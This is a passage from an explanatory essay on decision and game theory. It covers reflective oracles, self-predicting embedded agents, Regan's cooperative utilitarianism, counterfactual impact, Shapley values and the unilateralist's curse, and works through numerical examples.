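No ordinary program can act as a perfect reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can make a series of guesses at each answer that eventually converges on the right one. But the program can't show how close its current guess is. It might give the same answer for a million steps and then change it, so Anna couldn't know whether to rely on the answer when she had to choose. The 2016 paper calls its solution "purely theoretical", but suggests that it could lead to practical methods.

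The players also have to use the same oracle. In the game where the bakers choose between the station and the square, more than one set of answers is consistent. One oracle could predict that Anna will go to the station and Ben to the square, and another could predict the reverse. Each would be right if both bakers consulted it. But if Anna uses the first and Ben uses the second, each expects the other at the square, so both go to the station and earn 1 each.

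A shared oracle therefore helps players coordinate, much as an agreement or a custom would. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

In principle, then, every player can treat the others as part of an uncertain world, even when the others do the same. This answers the worry that St. Jules's method is circular, but not Manheim's complaint that the necessary information is unavailable, since these players need unlimited computing time and a shared oracle. Without those, Anna has to stop the regress somewhere. Nagel's guessing games suggest she could often assume that other people reason only one or two steps ahead.

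### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that treat their own choices as evidence about the other players' strategies, unlike the players in Wyeth and colleagues' main results. These *embedded* agents have beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which describes everything that will happen, including what the agent will do. They update these beliefs on both their observations and their own actions.

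Suppose Anna is about to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against her twin, with the same payoffs as before. She considers four universes:

| Universe | Probability | Anna's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 3 |
| Only Anna cooperates | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only her twin cooperates | 0.05 | 5 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 1 |

If Anna cooperates, she can rule out the last two universes, so the probability that her twin cooperates becomes 0.45/0.5 = 90%. If she defects, it falls to 10%. With these probabilities, cooperating again has the higher expected value under the evidential formula. A causal reasoner would keep the probability at 50% for both acts, and so would defect.

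Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential formula because it allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning doesn't, and because it suits current AI models, which learn to estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily work out the effects of an intervention. Neither reason would persuade Lewis that Anna should cooperate, because the first assumes that the cooperation is rational and the second is about what is convenient to build.

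The method also requires an agent to give each of her possible acts a positive probability before she chooses. Otherwise she would have to divide by zero to work out what an act would be evidence for. Levi would object that she can't have such probabilities while deciding.

Agents could be correlated because developers may run many copies of the same AI model, because related organisms share genes, or because agents with similar problems may arrive at similar solutions. Meulemans and colleagues add a more general argument, based on a prior that gives simpler universes a higher probability. Describing two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies of one program takes only 1,000 bits and a short instruction to copy it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment.

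"Some information" may not be enough for cooperation. If the instruction to copy takes 10 bits, the prior probability that the other agent is an exact copy is around one in a thousand. To cooperate with these payoffs, Anna needs to think the other player is at least 71% likely to choose as she does. An agent that starts with this prior would usually need much more evidence of similarity before cooperating with a stranger.

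Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium for embedded agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best reply given her beliefs, including her beliefs about how similar the others are to her. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best reply given how similar the agents really are. They prove that if embedded agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play gets arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. It approaches an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions.

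The difference matters because agents learn only about the acts they take. Suppose two near-copies meet repeatedly and always defect. Their forecasts are always correct, but since neither ever cooperates, neither sees what the other would do in that case. Each could go on believing that the other would defect regardless, which would give it a reason to keep defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the grain of truth condition either by extending reflective oracles to embedded agents or by using a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that can make consistent forecasts about programs that use the same predictor. They prove that one exists, but like a reflective oracle, it is a mathematical ideal that an agent could not run.

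In this theory, if an agent's beliefs about universes contain a grain of truth, her forecasts become accurate whatever rule she uses to choose her acts, evidential or not. The embedded equilibria do depend on evidential reasoning, because a best reply in them is defined by the evidential formula. Cooperation with a twin in a single round depends on it too. In a repeated game, causal reasoners can also cooperate because each expects the other to punish a defection, as Kalai and Lehrer's example shows.

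## When several agents share a goal: coordination and credit

People who want exactly the same thing can still end up with less than they could have had, even though, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, they gain nothing by cheating each other.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate, and both want to do as much good as possible. Project P produces 15 units of value if it receives $2,000, but nothing if it receives only $1,000. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. Alice chooses between P and Q, and Bob between P and R. Because they share a goal, each cell of the payoff table has only one number, the total value.

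| | Bob: P | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice: Q | 10 | 20 |

If both fund P, they produce 15. Neither can improve on this alone, because if Alice switched to Q, P would fail and the total would fall to 10. Both funding P is therefore an equilibrium, even though they could produce 20 by funding Q and R.

If Alice thinks Bob will fund P with probability b, her expected values are:

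P: 15b + 10(1 − b) = 10 + 5b

Q: 10b + 20(1 − b) = 20 − 10b

She should fund P only if b is above 2/3. If she has no idea what Bob will do and gives each option a probability of 1/2, she should fund Q. But if Bob has always supported P, she may be right to join him, and he may be right to keep supporting it because he expects her to join.

If Alice can act first and Bob can see what she does, the problem disappears. She funds Q, and he then funds R because 20 is more than 10. Telling him her plan should work almost as well, since she has no reason to lie to someone who shares her goal.

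### Doing the best thing given what others do

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, showed that this problem affects act-utilitarianism in general. In his main example, two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0. Suppose neither pushes. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, so both have satisfied act-utilitarianism, but the result is worth 4 less than if both had pushed.

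If a group achieves the best joint result, each member satisfies act-utilitarianism, because if any of them could improve the result by acting differently alone, it wouldn't be the best. But everyone can also satisfy the theory when the group gets a worse result, as long as no one could improve it alone.

Regan accepts that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but he points out that act-utilitarianism isn't what makes this obvious. Arguing that they must do the same thing because they are in identical positions doesn't help either. He changes the numbers so that the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. If they had to do the same thing, they would both push and get 3, when they could have had 4.

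Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the people who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if all it does is specify which act each person should perform. The original example shows why. When Poof doesn't push, the result is 0 if Whiff pushes and 6 if he doesn't, so an adaptable theory can't require Whiff to push. For the same reason, it can't require Poof to push when Whiff doesn't. But then they both satisfy the theory when neither pushes, and they get 6 instead of the 10 they would get if both pushed.

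*Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about the book, drew the objection that Whiff and Poof could talk to each other. The reply was that they might agree to push and then both fail to, and each would still have done the best thing given what the other did. This is correct, but it matters less to someone deciding what to do. Whiff should push if he thinks Poof is more than 37.5% likely to push, and an agreement would usually make him much more confident than that.

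In the same discussion, Toby Ord suggested that groups, as well as individuals, can have obligations. On this view, Whiff and Poof together ought to push, even if neither ought to push alone. The post's author replied that individuals, not sets of people, make decisions, so it isn't clear what force an obligation on a set would have.

### Cooperating with whoever will cooperate

Regan's own theory, *cooperative utilitarianism*, specifies how people should decide as well as what they should do. Each person should first identify everyone else who is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best result, then work out the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave, and do their part.

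If Whiff and Poof both satisfy this theory, each recognises the other as a cooperator, and they both push. If Poof is selfish and won't push, Whiff is the only member of the group of cooperators. The best plan for a group of one is to do what act utilitarianism recommends, so Whiff doesn't push and gets 6 instead of 0.

Cooperators can find it hard to identify each other. Poof may mean well but wrongly think that Whiff is selfish, and so not push. Or he may know that Whiff means well but wrongly think that Whiff considers him selfish. Regan argues that people can cooperate without working through endless beliefs about beliefs, as long as they get the first few right and have no false ones at higher levels. But his theory describes what people achieve if they identify each other correctly. If Whiff isn't sure about Poof, he still has to estimate the probability that Poof will push.

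Using the procedure can also do harm. Regan imagines a mad telepath who will blow up Macy's if he detects Whiff using it. More realistically, working out who will cooperate may take more time than the result is worth. Regan concedes that this makes his theory imperfect, but argues that every theory must fail in some possible case and that his fails only in rare ones.

In 2017 the philosopher Evan Williams proposed a modified version called *recursive consequentialism*, under which people should be given whatever advice will have good consequences if they are given it. Those consequences include everything that follows from accepting the advice, so Whiff needn't be advised to use a procedure that would provoke the telepath. The theory also lets people with different ideas of what is good cooperate. But whether "push" is good advice for Whiff depends on what Poof will do. If Poof ignores all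 advice and never pushes, advising Whiff to push achieves nothing.

If Whiff uses *team reasoning*, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, he asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the best plan for the pair and carries out his part. If Poof isn't reasoning as a member of the team, Whiff may push alone and get 0.

Bacharach's answer was to account for the chance of such failures when choosing the plan. Suppose everyone knows that Whiff will follow the team's plan, but that Poof will follow it only with probability w and otherwise won't push. A plan for both to push is then worth 10w, and a plan for neither to push is worth 6, so the team should plan to push only if w is above 60%.

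Team reasoning can differ from choosing the best act given a forecast. Suppose w is 50%, and Whiff assumes that a cooperative Poof will push. Pushing is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and not pushing is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, so he pushes. A team reasoner instead compares the two plans, finds that the plan to push is worth 5 and the plan not to push is worth 6, and doesn't push. The team reasoner does better because he doesn't take the cooperative Poof's choice as given, but this works only if a cooperative Poof reaches the same conclusion about the plan.

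### Why individual impacts don't add up

When people work together, they often also want to know how much of the result each of them produced. Suppose Alice and Bob have both funded P, and each would have done so regardless of what the other did. Without Alice's money, P would have failed and the total would have been 0 instead of 15, so her counterfactual impact is 15. Bob's is also 15. Their impacts sum to 30, but they produced only 15 between them.

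Neither figure is wrong. Alice's impact is the difference between the actual world and one in which only she is missing, and Bob's is the difference between the actual world and one in which only he is missing. Their joint impact is the difference between the actual world and one in which both are missing. The same applies when one person performs several acts. Suppose you pull a drowning child out of a pond, call an ambulance and give first aid until it arrives. If you had skipped any one of these, the child might have died, but together they saved only one life.

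Individual impacts can also sum to less than the group's impact. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus, so each had a counterfactual impact of roughly zero. But if neither had lived, the world might not have had calculus for a long time.

These figures mislead when someone adds them up, as a charitable movement might if it totalled the impacts its organisations report. They also mislead when compared across different situations. The forum user rohinmshah, who came up with the example of Alice and Bob, argued that people who maximise their own counterfactual impact would prefer P, because each has an impact of 15 if both fund P, but only 10 if one funds Q and the other funds R. But Alice can't choose between those situations, because they also depend on Bob's choice. If he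 is going to fund R, she would lower the total from 20 to 10 by choosing P, which she would never do if she calculated her impact correctly.

### Dividing the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. If the people involved in a project join one at a time, each adds something to what the people already there could have achieved. A person's Shapley value is the average of what she adds over all the possible orders of joining.

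Write v(S) for the value that a group S could produce by itself. If there are n people, the Shapley value of person i is

φ(i) = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and s is the number of people in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i does.

If calculus is worth 1 and Newton joins first, he adds 1 and Leibniz adds nothing. The reverse holds if Leibniz joins first. Each therefore adds 1/2 on average, and the two shares sum to the full value. If Alice and Bob fund P and neither could have produced anything alone, whoever joins first adds 0 and whoever joins second adds 15, so each gets 7.5.

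People who play different roles can get very different shares. Suppose a charity has a job worth 100 that any one of three equally good applicants could do, and the applicants would otherwise be idle. The charity adds 100 unless it comes first in the order, which happens a quarter of the time, so its Shapley value is 75. The applicants share the other 25, so each gets about 8.3, including the two who don't get the job. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is 0, because another could have taken the job.

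The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies four axioms, which Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, sets out:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to what everyone produces together.
- *Symmetry*: people who contribute identically get the same share.
- *Additivity*: a person's share of two games combined is the sum of her shares of each.
- *Null player*: someone who never adds anything gets nothing.

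As Hart explains, H. P. Young later showed that one could replace the last two axioms with the requirement that a person's share depend only on what she adds to each group.

These are attractive conditions for dividing a reward or a bill, but none of them concerns what anyone is likely to do. The formula gives weight to every possible group, including groups that nobody expects to form.

### Choosing by one's share of the credit

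Nuño Sempere argues in *Shapley values* that people should also use this measure to decide what to do. Suppose 20 people can each produce 10 alone or join a project worth 100 that will fail unless all 20 take part. If they all join, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, but they produce only 100 in total, when they could have produced 200 by working alone. Someone who compared her Shapley value in the joint project, which is 5, with the 10 she could produce by herself would work alone.

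Comparing 100 with 10 has the same fault as the argument about Alice and Bob, because one person can't bring about the joint project by choosing it. If c is the probability that the other 19 will all join, joining has an expected value of 100c to her and working alone is worth 10, so she should join only if c is above 10%. If the others decide independently, each would have to be about 89% likely to join. So maximising expected value gives her no general reason to prefer the joint project.

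Now suppose the other 19 have already joined and can't withdraw. She can add 100 by joining or 10 by working alone, so she should join. If she chose by her Shapley value, she would still compare 5 with 10 and work alone, and the total value would be 90 lower.

Sempere also claims that if everyone chooses the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, they will maximise the total value per dollar. The case of Newton and Leibniz is a problem for this claim. Suppose calculus is worth 100 and each of them could instead make a different discovery worth 10. Each would get a Shapley value of 50 for inventing calculus, so both would invent it and produce 100 in total. If one of them had made the other discovery instead, they would have produced 110.

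A defender of the Shapley value could treat the choice as a single game, in which the two men together can produce 110 and each gets 55. But the men must first find the plan that produces 110, which they do by maximising the total. The Shapley value then divides the credit for that plan.

This is close to the dilemma that St. Jules put to Manheim. Shapley values add up to the total value, so a donor who maximises the sum of everyone's shares is maximising the total, which she could do without calculating any shares. If she maximises only her own share, she can make choices that lower the total. St. Jules thought Shapley values might still be useful for assigning credit afterwards, for example when a funder judges an organisation's track record.

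Manheim had recommended the Shapley value for cases in which other people haven't yet decided what to do. A commenter on his post gave an example of such a case in which it still goes wrong. Three teams can each try to develop something worth 8. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50% chance of success, and more than one success adds no further value.

| Teams that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value minus costs |
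|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

In the game with all three teams, the first to join adds 2, the second adds 0 and the third subtracts 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If a positive value is a reason to go ahead, all three will try and together produce 1, when they could have produced 2. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive value means only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should compare it with their other options. But if they have nothing else to do, the problem remains. The teams would do better to agree on which of them should stay out.

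Manheim had used a similar vaccine example to criticise counterfactual reasoning. If each of three companies has a 50% chance of success, each has only a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. He worried that all three might therefore decide not to try. The 12.5% figure is right for a company that is sure the other two will try. If it expects them to make the same calculation and give up, it should expect its own attempt to raise the chance of a vaccine by 50 percentage points. Manheim later edited his post to reflect his concession to St. Jules.

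### When a small share makes a large difference

Regan had rejected choosing by shares of credit long before this debate. In one of his cases, 100 people can each produce 1 unit alone or join a project worth 110 units, which needs at least 60 of them. Ninety-nine have joined. If Jones joins, his equal share is 1.1 units, so by this standard he should join, although the project doesn't need him and his 1 unit would be lost. In another case, the project is worth 50 units, and 59 of the 60 people it needs have joined. Jones's share would be 50/60, or about 0.83, which is less than he could produce alone, so by this standard he should stay out, although his joining would secure all 50 units.

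Larger numbers make the mistake more obvious. Suppose you can spend $2 to guarantee a $1bn benefit that would otherwise be lost. Because so many other people have contributed, you would get only a billionth of the credit, or $1. If you compared that with the cost, you wouldn't spend the money, and the world would lose $1bn.

Voting is the most familiar case. Suppose one candidate would be $10bn better for the country than the other, and a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. The expected value of her vote is $10,000, or $1,000 if her chance is one in ten million. Either amount is well worth a short walk to the polling station if she cares about everyone in the country.

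If 10 million people vote for the better candidate and he wins, an equal share of the credit is also $1,000. That share is the same whether he wins by one vote or by millions, so she can't use it to judge whether her vote is likely to matter. Multiplying the share by her one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election would be a worse mistake. The result would be a tenth of a cent, because she would have reduced the value of her vote twice to allow for the other voters.

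### What a position in a game is worth

The Shapley value is connected to expected utility. In *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, Roth (1977) considers a person with preferences between positions in different games, such as being one of two people who must agree on how to divide some money. He proves that her utility for a position equals its Shapley value if and only if she is neutral to two kinds of risk.

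A player who is neutral to ordinary risk values a coin toss between two games at the average of her values for playing each one. Strategic risk comes from not knowing what agreement, if any, the players will reach. Suppose two players will receive $15 if they agree on how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. A player who is neutral to strategic risk values her position at $7.50, but one who dislikes bargaining, or expects to do badly at it, might prefer a certain $6.

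A later chapter, *The expected utility of playing a game* (2009), stresses that people with different attitudes to risk have different utility functions. The Shapley value is therefore the utility of a position only for people with a particular attitude to risk.

Roth's result could help someone decide how much to pay to take part in a negotiation, but not what to demand during it. That depends on her beliefs about the other person, which the Shapley value leaves out. The Shapley value also measures what she can expect to receive for herself, but Alice doesn't receive 7.5 units of value when she and Bob fund P. If she is impartial, she doesn't care how much of the 15 counts as hers.

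### The unilateralist's curse

Alice and Bob agreed on how much good each project would do, but people who share a goal can disagree about whether an act would serve it. This causes trouble when any one of them can act alone.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

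Suppose that an act would be harmful, and that each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. If each acts on her own judgement, the probability that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five people each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 people it is about 88%. The act happens if the most optimistic person favours it, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is far too optimistic, even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased.

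The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can stop something good. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so a good resolution may fail because a single member misjudges it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People in this situation should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group no longer acts too often. They suggest three ways of doing this:

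- People can share their evidence and discuss it. This may not be possible if they can't identify each other, or if the evidence is itself dangerous to spread.
- Each person can correct her own estimate to allow for the possibility that she is the most optimistic.
- People can defer to a law, a custom or a vote, even if they still disagree with it. If they can't hold a vote, each can act only if she thinks a majority would approve.

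The second method is expected value maximisation done carefully. Suppose five scientists have each made the same discovery. Publishing it is equally likely to be good or bad, and the possible benefit and harm are equal in size. Each scientist has a 75% chance of judging correctly. A scientist who favours publication and considers only her own judgement puts the chance that publishing is good at 75%.

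But her decision matters only if none of the others publishes. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that she should therefore ask how likely publication is to be good in that case. If the others publish whenever they favour it, their silence means all four think it is bad. The chance that it is good is then only 1/28, or about 4%, so she should not publish.

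But it can't be right for them all to keep quiet whatever they think. A scientist who favours publication would then learn nothing from the others' silence, so she should trust her own judgement and publish. The post works out an equilibrium between these extremes, in which she publishes only some of the time. For five scientists, its formula gives a probability of about 43%. The table compares this with simpler methods.

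| Method | Harmful discovery published | Good discovery withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own judgement | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 14% |
| The tallest scientist decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Allowing for the others' silence prevents many of the harmful publications, but the scientists still make the wrong decision about 29% of the time on average. They would do slightly better to let the tallest scientist decide, which is Bostrom and colleagues' example of an arbitrary rule that works. Voting does much better because it uses everyone's judgement, but this advantage depends on the scientists making independent errors. If the same faulty experiment had misled them all, they would vote for the wrong decision.

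A group that wants to vote has to decide who is entitled to vote. If three countries could each cool the climate by releasing particles into the atmosphere, a vote among those three would leave out nearly everyone the decision affects. It might also leave out countries that could have developed the technology but chose not to because they thought it was dangerous.

Some people have also done good by defying their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures. They also accept that where people are already too deferential, the unilateralist's curse may push a group closer to the right amount of independent action. The case for conformity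 is therefore strongest where people win prizes for acting first, as scientists often do.

A vote can help even if someone ignores it, unlike the plan in which Whiff and Poof both push. In the example with five people who each have a 10% chance of error, a majority vote that everyone respects lowers the chance of the harmful act from 41% to just under 1%. If one of them takes part in the vote but acts on her own judgement anyway, the chance is just over 10%.
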